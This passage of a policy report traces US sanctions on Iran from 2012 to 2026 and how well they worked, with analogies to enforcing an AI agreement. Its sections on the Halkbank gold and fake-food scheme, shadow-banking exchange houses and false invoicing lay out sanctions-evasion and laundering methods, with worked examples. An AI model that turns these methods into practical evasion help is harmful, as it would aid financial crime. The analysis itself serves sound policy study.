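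In March the EU had also forbidden SWIFT to serve Iranian banks under EU sanctions. SWIFT announced the disconnection on March 15 and carried it out two days later. Its chief executive called it "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" in a statement (Swift, 2012). About 30 banks lost the service, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). American sanctions had already cut many of them off from dollar payments, but the disconnection made it much harder for them to send or receive money in other currencies.

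### Oil money that could not go home

The Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 then restricted Iran's use of the money it still earned by narrowing the exception for oil buyers. From February 6, 2013, a bank kept its protection only if the payment was for trade between its own country and Iran, and the money went into an account in that country and stayed out of Iran. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Sanctions Against Iran* described this as "locking up" the revenue.

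Suppose a South Korean refiner bought $100 million of Iranian crude. It would pay the money into an Iranian account at a bank in South Korea. Iran could spend it on South Korean goods, or on food and medicine, but could not bring it home or use it to buy machinery in Germany. If Iran found only $60 million of permitted goods it wanted, the other $40 million would stay in the account. The restriction also benefited South Korean exporters, who gained a customer with few other places to spend its money.

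The United States could not freeze these accounts itself because foreign banks held them. It relied on the banks' fear of losing their exceptions to keep the money there. Some of the money still got out, notably through a gold trade involving Turkey's Halkbank.

### Bank of Kunlun

On July 31, 2012, a month after granting China its exception, Washington cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from the U.S. financial system. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kunlun Bank in China and Elaf Bank in Iraq* (2012), Kunlun had provided hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of services to more than six blacklisted Iranian banks. The Treasury said it had moved about $100 million for one of them, Bank Tejarat, in early 2012, and had made at least one payment for an affiliate of the Revolutionary Guards. American banks had ten days to close any accounts they held for Kunlun. The Treasury imposed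 the same penalty on Elaf Islamic Bank, a private Iraqi bank, but lifted it the following May.

The law firm White & Case pointed out that the Treasury had acted under CISADA, whereas China's exception came from section 1245. The United States could therefore punish Kunlun for serving blacklisted banks while still letting China's much larger banks pay for oil.

Kunlun was well placed to withstand the sanctions. It began as a city bank in Karamay, an oil town in Xinjiang, and the state oil company CNPC became its main shareholder in 2009. Chen and Zhang (2018) reported in *China's Bank of Kunlun to stop receiving Iran payments* that Beijing chose it early in the 2010s as the main bank for oil payments to Iran, which shielded other Chinese banks from penalties. Most of its transactions were in yuan and euros, and many of its customers were state-owned companies. It had no American accounts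 after July 2012, so the United States could no longer influence it by threatening to close them. The bank even marketed a product called "Iran Connect". In 2017 it made a profit of 2.97 billion yuan (about $430 million) on assets worth $46 billion.

Kunlun's owner, CNPC, had more to lose. When the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, Kunlun stopped accepting payments from Iran, first in euros and then in yuan. It resumed that December, but only for humanitarian and other permitted goods. Bourse & Bazaar's *Policy Change at China's Bank of Kunlun Cuts Iran Sanctions Lifeline* reports that Pedram Soltani, a deputy president of Iran's chamber of commerce, suspected CNPC wanted to protect its interests in the American market. A government that wants a bank immune to dollar sanctions therefore has to consider who owns it, as well as where it keeps its accounts. Kunlun did not leave the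 business for good, according to the Treasury, which alleged in August 2025 that Iran was using its own messaging system to connect with the bank (WorldECR, 2025).

The warning was enough to deter most banks. By the end of 2020, OFAC had penalized only two banks, Kunlun and Elaf, through their correspondent accounts in this way, according to a note to *OFAC Iran FAQ 207*.

### The damage to Iran's economy

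Iran's exports of crude oil and condensate, a light oil that comes mostly from gas fields, fell from 2.6 million barrels a day in 2011 to just under 1.3 million in 2013, according to the Energy Information Administration. They rose to 1.4 million in 2014 as China and India bought more. Buyers found similar oil in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Iraq, Nigeria and Angola. Without those supplies, the exceptions would have been much harder to qualify for. Adam Szubin, the Treasury's acting under secretary for financial intelligence in 2015, counted only crude in *Testimony on Iran of Acting Under Secretary Szubin*. He said exports fell from 2.5 million to 1.1 million barrels a day between the start of 2012 and March 2015, and the number of buyers dropped from about twenty to six.

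Estimates of the lost revenue are less consistent. Szubin said in March 2015 that the sanctions had cost Iran more than $200 billion in exports since 2012. That July, *Testimony of Treasury Secretary Jacob J. Lew* put the loss of oil revenue at more than $160 billion. Neither official explained how the Treasury had reached its figure. The price of oil had also fallen sharply, to about $60 a barrel by March 2015, which reduced Iran's income further but was not a result of the sanctions.

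Iran still could not use much of the money it did earn. USIP's *US Treasury: Iran Remains in Economic Hole* quotes the Treasury as saying in 2014 that restrictions applied to the vast majority of Iran's roughly $100 billion in foreign reserves. *Written Testimony of Adam J. Szubin* later stated that Iran would be able to use only a little more than $50 billion under the nuclear deal, in response to critics who warned that the deal would hand it about $100 billion. Iran had committed much of the rest to projects, including more than 50 with China, or lent it to Iranian borrowers who could not repay.

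The rial, Iran's currency, lost about 52% of its value between January 2012 and March 2015, and inflation peaked at 40%. According to VOA (2015), Lew said that output had shrunk by 9% in the two years to March 2014, and that the economy was 15 to 20% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The 15 to 20% estimate assumes that Iran would have kept growing as it had before 2012. Iran also suffered from corruption and a weak banking system, so the sanctions may not account for the whole gap. But oil exports fell so far, and so soon after the new measures, that the sanctions must have caused much of the damage.

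### Did the pressure produce the nuclear deals?

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran halted progress on its nuclear program and rolled back parts of it in return for limited sanctions relief. The same countries reached a full agreement in July 2015. The United States promised to suspend its secondary sanctions on Iran's oil, banking and shipping once inspectors had verified Iran's first steps, but it kept its own trade embargo, and Iranian banks still could not clear dollars through New York.

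Lew told senators that Iran would never have negotiated without the sanctions. Peter Harrell largely agrees in his Brookings brief, crediting the Obama administration with using the pressure to reach a deal. Lew was defending an agreement his own government had negotiated, and his department had designed much of the pressure. His claim is still plausible, because sanctions relief was Iran's main gain and Washington kept most of the pressure on during the talks. By Szubin's estimate, Iran lost over $40 billion in oil exports in 2014, more than four times the value of that year's interim relief.

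The timing suggests that economic pain did not lead directly to concessions. By June 2012 Iran's crude exports had fallen by about 40%, but American officials complained that Iran had not seriously answered a proposal made the month before. The interim deal came 17 months later, more than three years after CISADA, and Iran's nuclear program advanced in the meantime. A similar delay could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, since a violator might train several generations of models in three years.

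In June 2013, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president. He had promised to revive the economy and favored a less confrontational approach to the nuclear talks, and the interim deal followed within six months. The sanctions had helped create the economic problems he promised to fix, so they may have worked partly by making his platform more attractive, although his election is often treated as an alternative explanation for the deal. Iran's supreme leader, who had the final say, also had to approve the negotiations. Szubin took that approval as a sign that the leader understood the need for economic gains, but he was inferring the leader's private reasoning.

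The terms on offer had changed too. Since 2006 the Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, for bombs. The interim deal instead envisaged a limited enrichment program, and the final agreement allowed one. In Senate testimony published by FDD (2015), a Washington think tank, a critic objected that Iran could eventually have "an industrial-size enrichment program". The change in terms suggests that the sanctions did not force Iran to accept Washington's original demand. Szubin thought it unrealistic to expect more pressure to make Iran give up its nuclear infrastructure. The sanctions probably made Iran more willing to bargain, while the offer on enrichment gave its leaders terms they could accept. Because the offer and the election came so close together, it is hard to tell how much either would have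 achieved without the other.

Allied support explains much of the pressure. The EU's purchases alone equaled nearly half of the fall in Iran's exports between 2011 and 2013, and Europe chose to end them. Some other partners were less willing. South Korea, a longtime friend of Iran, joined the sanctions under American pressure, according to a chapter by Deokjun Ha summarized by Gordon (2025), in *Legality, Legitimacy, and Accountability*. Lew and Szubin said that the partners had accepted the costs to get a nuclear settlement, and Lew predicted that they would "balk" if Washington rejected one and demanded more. The US withdrawal from the deal in 2018 tested that prediction.

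## Sanctions on Iran without most allies, 2018–2026

President Trump took the United States out of the nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, and restored the suspended sanctions in two stages that August and November. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, and Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China all opposed the withdrawal. Lew had predicted that America's partners would balk at resuming the pressure. Their governments did, but most of their large companies complied with the sanctions.

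The French oil company Total had a contract to develop an Iranian gas field. Eight days after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, Total announced that it would leave unless Washington exempted the project. It said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that Americans owned more than 30% of its shares. The French government wanted to keep the deal alive, but it could not replace those banks and shareholders. INSTEX, a company that France, Germany and Britain set up in 2019 to support trade with Iran without dollars, handled almost no business.

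### The end of the oil waivers

In November 2018 the Trump administration let eight economies keep buying Iranian oil for 180 days: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Turkey, Italy and Greece. It granted these waivers under the same exception Obama had used, but it wanted Iran's exports to reach zero quickly. In April 2019 it announced that it would not renew any of them, and they expired at the start of May.

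Iran's exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in the spring of 2018 to less than 500,000 by late 2019, although estimates vary because tankers carrying Iranian oil often switch off their tracking signals. India, Japan and South Korea stopped buying. South Korean banks also froze about $7 billion of Iran's earlier oil revenue until 2023, when the United States let most of it move to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange.

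### Independent refineries and the yuan trade

China's large state oil companies mostly stopped buying Iranian crude openly in 2019, because they borrow and invest abroad and had a lot to lose from US sanctions. Smaller private refineries, known as "teapots", took their place. Many of them sell their fuel only in China and have little use for dollars. These refineries buy most of Iran's crude, according to the US Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran's Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet*. Some estimates cited by DW put China's share of Iran's oil exports in 2024 at more than 90%.

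Tankers from Iran often transfer their oil to other tankers at sea, commonly off Malaysia, which makes its origin harder to trace. The US Treasury described one such transfer in May 2025, after which the oil went to China. The refineries pay mainly in yuan, which Iranian exchange houses convert into other currencies, as Energy Connects' *US Sanctions Iranian Exchanges, China Terminal on Oil Purchases* reported. The refineries' own payments therefore do not have to pass through New York.

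Iran also sells at a discount. A refinery that saved $5 a barrel on a cargo of two million barrels would save $10 million, and if it had no dollar accounts, American banks could do little to penalize it. OFAC can still put the refinery on the SDN list, which may drive away its larger banks and suppliers, but small local banks can keep handling its yuan payments.

By 2024 Iran was again exporting about 1.5 million barrels of oil a day. Supporters of tougher sanctions blame the Biden administration, which enforced them loosely, partly because it feared higher oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Loose enforcement explains some of the recovery, but tanker-tracking firms still put China's purchases at more than a million barrels a day in 2025, even though the Trump administration began sanctioning refineries that year. By then most of the buyers, ships and banks in the trade had little dollar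 business, so stricter enforcement had less effect than it would have had in 2018.

### Iran's nuclear advances

Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and began exceeding them in July 2019. The deal had capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations. In April 2021 Iran started enriching to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of this material, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions in September 2025, though Russia and China refused to recognize them.

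The sanctions had hurt Iran's economy for seven years while its nuclear program grew much more dangerous. Iran negotiated with the Biden administration in 2021 and 2022 and with the Trump administration in the spring of 2025, but neither round produced an agreement.

The lack of allies is only part of the explanation. In 2018 Washington demanded far more than Obama had, including that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether and withdraw its forces from Syria. Iran had also accepted limits in exchange for sanctions relief, then lost the relief even though it kept to them. A state considering an AI agreement could see from this that a new president might restore sanctions even if it complied.

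### The war and Economic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran responded by striking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which blocked oil and gas exports from the Gulf, and the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports in April, according to *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working* (Shalal, 2026).

The war with Iran made Washington more reluctant to remove Iranian oil from the market. In late March, a month into the war and with energy prices rising steeply, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent issued a 30-day sanctions waiver that let anyone buy Iranian oil already at sea, California Insider reported.

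The United States changed direction in April 2026 with a campaign called Economic Fury. On April 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury had written to two Chinese banks, which he would not name. He had warned them of secondary sanctions "if we can prove there is Iranian money flowing through your accounts", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026). Banks in Hong Kong, Oman and the United Arab Emirates also received letters, according to IntelliNews' *US taps Gulf allies, warns Chinese banks in stepped-up Iran sanctions push*. As under CISADA, the private warnings gave each bank a chance to close the accounts quietly.

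On April 24 OFAC listed Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian), which it described as China's second-largest independent refinery. The US Treasury alleged that Hengli had bought billions of dollars of Iranian oil, some of it from the sales arm of Iran's armed forces. Three tankers alone had delivered more than five million barrels. OFAC listed about 40 shipping firms and vessels along with Hengli, and an oil terminal in Qingdao a week later. Earlier in Trump's second term it had listed four other independent refineries.

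The Chinese government responded in May by ordering companies not to comply with the sanctions on the five refineries. Trump visited Beijing the same month. On the flight home he told reporters that he had discussed lifting sanctions on Chinese companies that buy Iranian oil and would decide within days, Scripps News reported. Because he was publicly considering this three weeks after the Hengli listing, a Chinese banker would have had reason to doubt that Washington was about to escalate.

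### Operation Economic Outcast

Talks to end the war stalled over the summer. On August 24, after Trump had promised an "economic D-Day", Bessent announced a larger campaign, Operation Economic Outcast. In the US Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, he promised to cut every economic lifeline "until Tehran stands alone".

The main legal change let OFAC list anyone, anywhere, whom it found to be operating in any of five sectors of Iran's economy: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. A gold dealer in Dubai, for instance, could be listed for taking part in Iran's gold trade, even if none of his customers was under sanctions. OFAC already had similar power over Iran's financial and oil sectors.

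The immediate penalties were much smaller than the announcement suggested. OFAC listed nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and the State Department separately listed others, including seven members of Iran's defense leadership. A week later, the law firm Debevoise wrote in *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) that Washington had announced "only limited new sanctions" and was relying mostly on the threat of more. The Treasury promised each country a "defined timeline" for shutting down its Iranian business but published no dates, and Bessent said "I'm not going to set a timeline" (Axios, *Bessent unveils sanctions designed to cripple Iran*). A private deadline lets a government comply without appearing to give in, but it also lets Washington quietly leave the deadline unenforced, so bankers learn little about whether Washington will carry out its threats.

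*World mostly shrugs off Bessent's 'D-Day' Iran sanctions threat* (Roy and Sykes, 2026) reports that few countries reacted in the first week. Bessent had demanded that every foreign branch of Iran's Bank Melli close, but staff at its Abu Dhabi branch were still working. Turkey had received no formal guidance. Pakistan, which was mediating between the two sides, said it was "not obliged" to respond to unilateral sanctions. The United Arab Emirates had promised earlier in August to cut off trade and financial dealings with Iran, but it called this a sovereign decision based on its own security, and some flights and banking links continued. American officials were still asking Britain for a statement of support. In 2012, by contrast, the European Union adopted its own oil embargo before the main American measures took effect.

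Daniel Fried, a former State Department sanctions coordinator, thought the campaign could help but would need time and possibly concessions to partners, particularly in the Gulf. He said the announcement "did not live up to the hype" (Lawder and Pamuk, 2026, *US threatens countries doing business with Iran, but holds off on penalties*).

### The VTB listing

Bessent had promised sanctions on a major financial institution by the end of the first week. The Treasury instead proposed to cut off the Emirati branches of an Egyptian bank, Banque Misr, and then sanctioned Golden Global, a small investment bank in Istanbul. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Golden Global was the first bank in a NATO country targeted in the campaign.

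On September 14 OFAC listed VTB, Russia's second-largest bank. VTB had opened offices in Iran, exchanged correspondent accounts with sanctioned Iranian banks, and built a system for settling trade in rials and rubles, according to Al-Monitor's *US hits major Russian bank VTB with Iran-linked sanctions* (2026). Such accounts let an Iranian importer pay in rials and a Russian exporter receive rubles without any American bank seeing the payment.

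VTB was large, but it had almost no dollar business left to lose because the United States had cut it off in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and listed it again in January 2025. The new listing mainly affected banks in third countries, which now risked penalties under the Iran program too if they handled significant business for VTB, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals*. Sanctioning VTB shows that Washington was willing to punish a big bank when doing so cost the American economy very little.

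### Iran's economy in December 2026

On December 2 Bessent declared the campaign a success, crediting it with halting Iran's oil trade in 100 days, driving its currency to a record low and cutting its access to the networks it uses to move money. Shalal reported that the Treasury had added 185 entities, 66 individuals and 31 vessels in its latest measures, which brought the total since February 2025 to 1,700, with more to come.

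Iran's economy was in very bad shape. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *US Treasury says progress made in isolating Iran's economy*, food prices were rising sharply and the rial had recently fallen to three million to the dollar. It was at two million on the day Bessent launched the campaign, so it lost a third of its dollar value in about 14 weeks.

The naval blockade caused most of the fall in Iran's oil exports. It had already stopped most of them before Operation Economic Outcast began, according to August reports by Axios and by Roy and Sykes. The new sanctions may have made it harder for Iran to spend or move what money it had left, and may have contributed to the rial's fall. Nobody can separate their effects from those of the war and the blockade, which were damaging the economy at the same time.

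Iran's leaders gave mixed signals about how much the pressure mattered. In August President Masoud Pezeshkian admitted shortages and said Iran should end the war while it was in a strong position. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and chief negotiator, warned that military power would not save a country whose people were hungry, but he also claimed that Iran's trading partners "do not take these U.S. statements seriously at all". In December the Foreign Ministry called the American measures a "crime against humanity". Bessent was still promising to continue the pressure until Iran understood that it could never have a nuclear weapon, which suggests that Iran had not yet accepted Washington's terms.

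### Comparison with 2010–2015

| | 2010–2015 | 2018–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allied support** | EU oil embargo, UN sanctions, and gradual cuts by Asian buyers | Most governments opposed the sanctions, but large companies complied; UN sanctions returned in September 2025 | Israel fought alongside the United States; the UAE promised to cut ties; few others joined |
| **Oil exports** | From 2.6 million barrels a day in 2011 to just under 1.3 million in 2013 | From about 2.5 million in spring 2018 to under 500,000 in late 2019, then about 1.5 million in 2024 | Mostly halted, chiefly by the naval blockade |
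| **Time to effect** | Crude exports down about 40% within six months of the main oil law | Down about 80% within a year and a half of the withdrawal | Impossible to separate from the war and blockade |
| **Iran's response** | Interim deal in 2013 and full deal in 2015 | Enrichment to 60%; talks but no agreement | Attacks on shipping; American terms apparently still not accepted in December |

The collapse of Iran's exports in 2018 and 2019 is strong evidence that the United States can do enormous economic damage without the support of allied governments. Exports fell further than they had under Obama because companies such as Total chose access to the American market over business with Iran.

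Allied support seems to have mattered more for keeping Iran's oil sales down over time. During the first campaign, Iran's remaining customers were countries whose governments had agreed to buy less and so had a reason to watch their own refiners. After 2019, the largest remaining buyer was a country whose government rejected the sanctions and had little interest in enforcing them. However, the first campaign lasted only a few years before the deal, and evasion might also have become widespread if the campaign had lasted as long as the second.

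### Why Washington spared the large Chinese banks

Obama could let Chinese banks pay for Iranian oil as long as China bought less of it. Trump ended that exception in 2019, so his administration could no longer call a modest reduction compliance. By 2026 it was demanding that China, which bought 80 to 90% of Iran's oil, stop buying it altogether. The obvious way to enforce the demand was to threaten the banks. The administration sanctioned Chinese refineries, traders and shipping companies, but in early December no large Chinese bank was known to be under sanctions.

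On August 24 reporters asked Bessent why he was not immediately imposing secondary sanctions on Iran's trading partners. He replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" He added that countries should have time to change their behavior and insisted that nobody was beyond the reach of American sanctions. But he had publicly acknowledged that carrying out the threat in full could be disastrous for the United States as well.

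Chinese banks rely heavily on dollar financing and payment networks, as Arise News noted, so losing access would hurt them severely. But American companies pay Chinese suppliers through these banks, and American financial firms trade with them. In November 2023 hackers attacked the New York brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The attack disrupted trading in US government bonds, though it affected only one subsidiary for a few days. Freezing the whole bank's American assets would do far more damage.

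Beijing could also retaliate. Sanctions on Chinese banks could have ended a November 2025 deal that kept Chinese rare earths flowing to American manufacturers and capped American tariffs. Experts said Washington was especially worried about Chinese limits on critical mineral exports (Lawder, Pamuk and Shahzad, 2026, *US unveils 'economic D-Day' of sanctions to isolate Iran*).

Action was even less likely because Xi Jinping was due in Washington in late September, and Trump wanted to preserve both the trade truce and his relationship with Xi. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line, thought Beijing was betting that Trump would not risk the summit by targeting major Chinese companies (Tang and Amiri, 2026, *The U.S. declared an 'onslaught' on Iran. China's banks got a pass*). Washington also had a reason to wait because the blockade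 had already reduced Chinese purchases of Iranian oil without any action against a bank.

A summit is temporary, but any very large bank would pose the same underlying problem. As a bank grows, it has more dollar business to lose, but punishing it would also do more damage to the United States, so its managers may conclude that Washington would back down. Past some size, further growth may make a bank harder to threaten.

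An earlier episode gave Chinese companies some evidence for this view. In September 2019 the Treasury sanctioned two subsidiaries of the Chinese shipping group COSCO for carrying Iranian oil. Oil companies rushed to replace COSCO's tankers, and the cost of hiring large tankers rose sharply worldwide. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on the main tanker company four months later. Cutting off a large bank would be much more disruptive than cutting off a fleet of tankers.

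Even a doubtful threat can influence a large bank. If its dollar business is worth $50 billion and it earns $50 million from Iranian customers, it is better off dropping them unless it thinks the chance of punishment is below 0.1%. This may be why so much of the Iranian trade goes through smaller institutions, and why China's order in May left its biggest banks caught between Beijing and the risk of losing access to the American financial system, as Fortune (2026) put it. Stopping the oil trade would be much harder for a large bank than dropping a few Iranian accounts. It might have to investigate thousands of ordinary Chinese companies and turn away major refineries that Beijing had told it to serve. That would cost it far more than $50 million, so the threat would have to be much more believable.

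Washington can make such a threat more believable by choosing a less damaging penalty, such as a fine or a restriction on one branch. It could also carry out one threat despite the damage, to make later ones more convincing. Repeating warnings without acting on them makes them less believable. In Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?*, sanctions experts said the Iran campaign could work only if Washington backed its threats with action.

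A large Chinese AI developer would probably use the same big banks. If it broke an AI agreement, Washington would have to decide whether stopping it was worth the financial damage avoided in the Iranian case. Washington might accept that damage, since it could see a forbidden training run as more dangerous than oil sales. But the threat would change the banks' behavior only if they believed Washington would accept that damage, and in 2026 they saw it hold back during a war.

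## How Iran evades sanctions, from the Halkbank scheme to shadow banking

Sanctions kept Iran from bringing home oil money held in foreign banks and made it hard for its importers to pay suppliers, whose banks avoided dealing with Iran. Starting in 2012, Iran got billions of dollars out of Turkey with the help of Halkbank, a state-owned Turkish bank, and Reza Zarrab, an Iranian-born gold trader in Istanbul. Iran now relies mainly on a network of exchange houses and foreign front companies that American officials call shadow banking.

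### Gold and invented food at Halkbank

Turkey bought oil and natural gas from Iran and paid into Iranian accounts at Halkbank. From February 2013, American rules locked up this money in Turkey except for permitted trade. US prosecutors alleged that Zarrab and senior Halkbank officials got around the restrictions by turning the money into gold:

1. Halkbank moved oil money from the Iranian accounts to Zarrab's companies and treated the transfers as payments for gold exports.
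2. The companies bought gold in Turkey and shipped it abroad, much of it to Dubai.
3. Zarrab's associates sold the gold in Dubai for cash.
4. Exchange houses and front companies used the proceeds to make payments for Iran. Dollar payments went through American banks, which saw the front companies' names but no sign of Iran.

The gold trade had a plausible legal cover until July 2013, because US sanctions penalized gold sales to Iran's government but not to private Iranians, and Halkbank maintained that the buyers were private. Turkey's recorded gold exports to Iran rose from about $54 million in 2011 to $6.5 billion in 2012.

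When Congress closed that gap, the participants switched to food, which was still exempt. Zarrab's companies posed as suppliers selling food to Iran, and Halkbank paid them out of the oil money for food that did not exist. Some documents carelessly listed Dubai as the origin of wheat, and the participants worried in intercepted conversations about papers that showed small ships carrying impossibly large cargoes.

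Prosecutors alleged that Halkbank helped Iran transfer about $20 billion in restricted funds, at least $1 billion of it through the US financial system. The payments that passed through the US system gave the United States a basis for criminal charges. For the rest of the money, the main US leverage was the threat to close Halkbank's American accounts.

### How the three cases ended

American agents arrested Zarrab in Miami in March 2016. He pleaded guilty the next year and became the main witness against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of Halkbank. Zarrab testified that he had paid Turkey's former economy minister more than €45 million in bribes, which the minister denied. A New York jury convicted Atilla in January 2018, and Judge Richard Berman sentenced him to 32 months in prison. Atilla returned to Turkey in July 2019, and within months the government put him in charge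 of the Istanbul stock exchange. Zarrab had spent time in jail after his arrest, but in July 2026 Berman spared him a prison sentence because of his cooperation and waived any forfeiture, according to *Sanctions Evader Zarrab Avoids Prison After Aiding U.S. Prosecutors* (Bloss and Hall, 2026).

Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in October 2019. The bank argued for years that it was immune as an arm of the Turkish state, but it lost. In March 2026, the Trump administration agreed to end the case. Halkbank admitted no guilt. It had to stay out of transactions that benefit Iran and hire a monitor to review its compliance, but it paid nothing (Cyprus Mail, *Turkey's Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations*, 2026). Judge Berman questioned the deal at a hearing, citing objections from a group representing American victims of terrorism (Bloomberg Law, *US Deal With Halkbank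 Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group*, 2026). He approved the dismissal on June 17, after the monitor, Ernst & Young, found no violations of the agreement.

Prosecutors openly gave diplomacy as the reason for dropping the Halkbank case. Turkey had helped to broker a ceasefire in Gaza and free hostages in 2025, and the State Department considered an American commitment to resolve the case "an important component of those diplomatic discussions", as quoted in Courthouse News' *US drops case against Turkish bank charged with laundering billions to Iran*.

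BNP Paribas, by contrast, had forfeited the full value of its illegal payments. On the same basis, Halkbank would have owed at least $1 billion. Other state-owned banks could reasonably conclude that their government may be able to negotiate away their punishment if it has something to offer Washington. Their managers have less reason to feel safe, because Atilla went to prison despite his employer's diplomatic value.

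### Matching importers with exporters

Halkbank kept billions of dollars of Iranian money in one place, where investigators could eventually find it, whereas shadow banking spreads the work of moving money among many small companies. The Treasury says Iran's central bank oversees the system (Shalal 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). Iranian banks set up affiliates called "rahbar" companies to manage their international payments. These affiliates use exchange houses in Iran, which form front companies abroad, often in free-trade zones with light regulation (Mondaq, *FinCEN alert AML compliance implications of IRGC sanctions evasion and illicit finance*).

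The exchange house's main job is to match Iranians who earn foreign money with Iranians who need it. Suppose an Iranian petrochemical company sells $10 million of plastics to a buyer in China, while an Iranian factory wants to buy $10 million of machinery from Italy. An exchange house in Tehran can arrange both payments:

1. The factory pays the exchange house $10 million worth of rials.
2. The Chinese buyer pays $10 million to the exchange house's front company in Hong Kong.
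3. The front company pays the Italian manufacturer for the machinery.
4. The exchange house pays the petrochemical company in rials, keeping a fee.

Rials have moved inside Iran and dollars outside it, but no money has crossed the border. The front company does not need an exact match each time. If the machinery cost only $8 million, the company could keep the other $2 million for the next importer and record the debt in the exchange house's books. These balances can grow large. The US Treasury said in July 2026 that one exchange house, Khandan, held more than $117 million in foreign currency for sanctioned Iranian banks.

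The $10 million payment to Italy can go through New York like any other dollar payment. The Hong Kong company can use its real name because OFAC has probably never heard of it, whereas BNP Paribas had to leave its Sudanese clients' names out of payment messages to get them past American filters. *How Billions in Iranian Money Passes Through U.S. Banks* (Jones and Tokar, 2026) cites officials and researchers who say that billions of dollars of Iranian money pass through American banks' clearing accounts this way each year. Some Iranian networks also use stablecoins. Chip smugglers hide behind shell companies like the one in Hong Kong.

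### False invoices

A bank that questions a transfer from a trading company in Dubai to Hong Kong will usually ask for an invoice and shipping documents. Trade-based laundering means falsifying those documents so that the transfer looks like payment for goods.

Suppose a front company in Dubai wants to move $400,000 to a partner in Hong Kong. The partner ships 1,000 pumps worth $600 each but bills $1,000 for each. The Dubai company pays $1 million for $600,000 worth of pumps, which leaves its partner with the extra $400,000. The bank's staff see a contract, an invoice and a real shipment, and they would need to know the pump market well to notice the inflated price.

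The companies could get the same result by billing for 1,000 pumps at the correct price of $600 and shipping only about 333. They could also send cheap pumps described as expensive ones, or send nothing, as in Halkbank's food trade. Undercharging moves value from the seller to the buyer, who can pay $600,000 for $1 million worth of goods, resell them and keep the difference.

Iranian oil sellers also hide where a cargo came from by blending Iranian crude with other oil and relabeling it with forged papers, most commonly as "Malaysian blend", according to Baker McKenzie's *FinCEN issues alert on IRGC money laundering through front companies*. The price and quantity on the invoice may still be accurate.

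### FinCEN's estimate of $14.7 billion

The best public figures on shadow banking come from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that receives American banks' reports of suspicious payments. In November 2026 it identified about $14.7 billion of activity potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking between January 2025 and August 2026. The most common route, from banks in mainland China to banks in the United Arab Emirates, accounted for about $2.6 billion. Banks in Singapore and Britain followed, sending $981 million and $922 million to Emirati banks (Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026)). Companies in the UAE were involved in $11.3 billion of the total (Christenson's *Treasury uncovers nearly $15B in possible Iranian shadow banking networks* (2026)).

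FinCEN had published a similar analysis of payments made in 2024. It started with transactions that banks or its own staff had connected to possible Iranian shadow banking, kept those of at least $500,000, and removed any whose link to Iran it could not corroborate. That left 2,027 transactions worth $9 billion, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN releases data showing $9 billion in Iranian shadow banking activity* (2025), or about $4.4 million each on average.

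The two totals work out to $750 million a month in 2024 and $735 million a month over the later 20 months, so the flow appears to have barely changed. During those 20 months, Washington resumed its "maximum pressure" policy and sanctioned many exchange houses. The comparison is rough, because banks may have become better at spotting Iranian payments, which could hide a real fall. It is also almost no help in judging the effects of Operation Economic Outcast or the UAE's own restrictions, because both began in the last two weeks of the period.

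The totals could be too high or too low. Hilotin (2026), in *Nearly $15 billion in possible Iranian 'shadow banking' flagged by US Treasury*, stressed that the money is "potentially linked" to Iran and that the $14.7 billion is not a confirmed total. Some of the companies may be innocent, and money that passes through several front companies could appear in the data more than once. But banks can report only what they notice, and payments in yuan between a Chinese refinery and an Iranian exchange house may never reach an American bank. The data are therefore better evidence that Iran still has substantial access to dollars than of the amount it moves.

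### The case against Banque Misr's Emirati branches

On August 28, 2026, FinCEN proposed to cut off the five Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank, under Section 311. Its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026) identified 103 potential Iranian front companies that had moved about $1.8 billion through the branches between January 2024 and June 2026. About $520 million of this moved in the final 12 months of that period. The annual rate was nearly 40% lower than in the previous 18 months, and the decline came before the Treasury announced any action against the bank.

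FinCEN described three of the 103 companies. Alpa Trading, which OFAC had listed in September 2025 for supporting an Iranian currency exchanger, moved more than $32 million through the branches. Naba Alzaki Raw Materials Trading, a front company for the Khandan exchange house, moved more than $29 million between March and July 2025. Midas Oil Trading made a single payment of just over $1 million. FinCEN relied on press reports to link that company to Iran's supreme leader.

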